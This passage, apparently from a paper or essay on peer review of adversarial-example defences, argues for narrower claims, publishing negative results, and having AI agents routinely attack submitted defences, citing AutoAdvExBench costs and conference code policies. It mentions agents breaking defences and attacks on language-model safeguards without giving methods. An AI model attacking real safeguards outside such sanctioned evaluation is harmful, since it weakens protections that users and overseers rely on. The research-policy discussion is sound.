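**Narrower claims.** Carlini believes that conferences accept a defence only if it claims to work under every threat model, preferably with high accuracy, and reject good papers with more limited aims. If so, reviewers are pushing designers towards claims that are almost certainly false. His evidence is his own experience of the field, and there is at least one exception. ICLR accepted one of the two defences that survived the 2018 re-test, though it had reported only about 16% accuracy under attack. Narrower claims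 would also make it easier for designers to attack their own defences, since they would have fewer kinds of attacker to consider.

**Accepting negative results.** Accepting papers about failed defences directly changes the designers' incentives. If a paper explaining why a defence failed is worth $N$ to them, designers gain from finding the flaw when $sL>V-N$, so even modest credit reduces the outside pressure needed. In 2026, NeurIPS began letting authors label a paper as a negative result, but it warns that the standard for significance and originality is high (NeurIPS, 2026). Its two examples are a proof that some definitions of fairness conflict and a famous paper that overturned a common explanation of why neural networks work on new data. A team whose defence failed for a familiar reason would have little chance of meeting that standard. A short public report with the code and the successful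 attack might suit such a team better, and would save others from trying the same idea.

**AI agents as routine checkers.** Agents have already broken some real defences without expert help, and attempts in the *AutoAdvExBench* tests cost at most about four dollars on average. At that price, a conference could run an attempt on each of 100 submissions for at most about 400 dollars, though someone would also have to get the code to run. This is easier now that USENIX and ACM CCS expect authors to supply their code within days of submitting.

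A successful attack is also easy to verify, because a short program can check the altered images that the agent returns. A reviewer could act on that result without knowing how to attack a defence. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence, and reviewers might wrongly treat it as proof that the defence is robust. Attacks on language-model defences would be harder to verify, because somebody would often have to judge whether a reply was harmful.

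Confidentiality limits who can run the agent. ACM CCS forbids reviewers from uploading any part of a submission to a public AI service, so the conference would need a private system, or the designers would have to run the check themselves and submit the log. USENIX already plans to run open-source software on its 2027 submissions to catch fabrications such as invented references, and encourages authors to use the same software first. A conference could do the same with an attacking agent. Designers would then have a selfish reason to find the easy breaks first, because they would know that the conference was going to attack their defence before publication.
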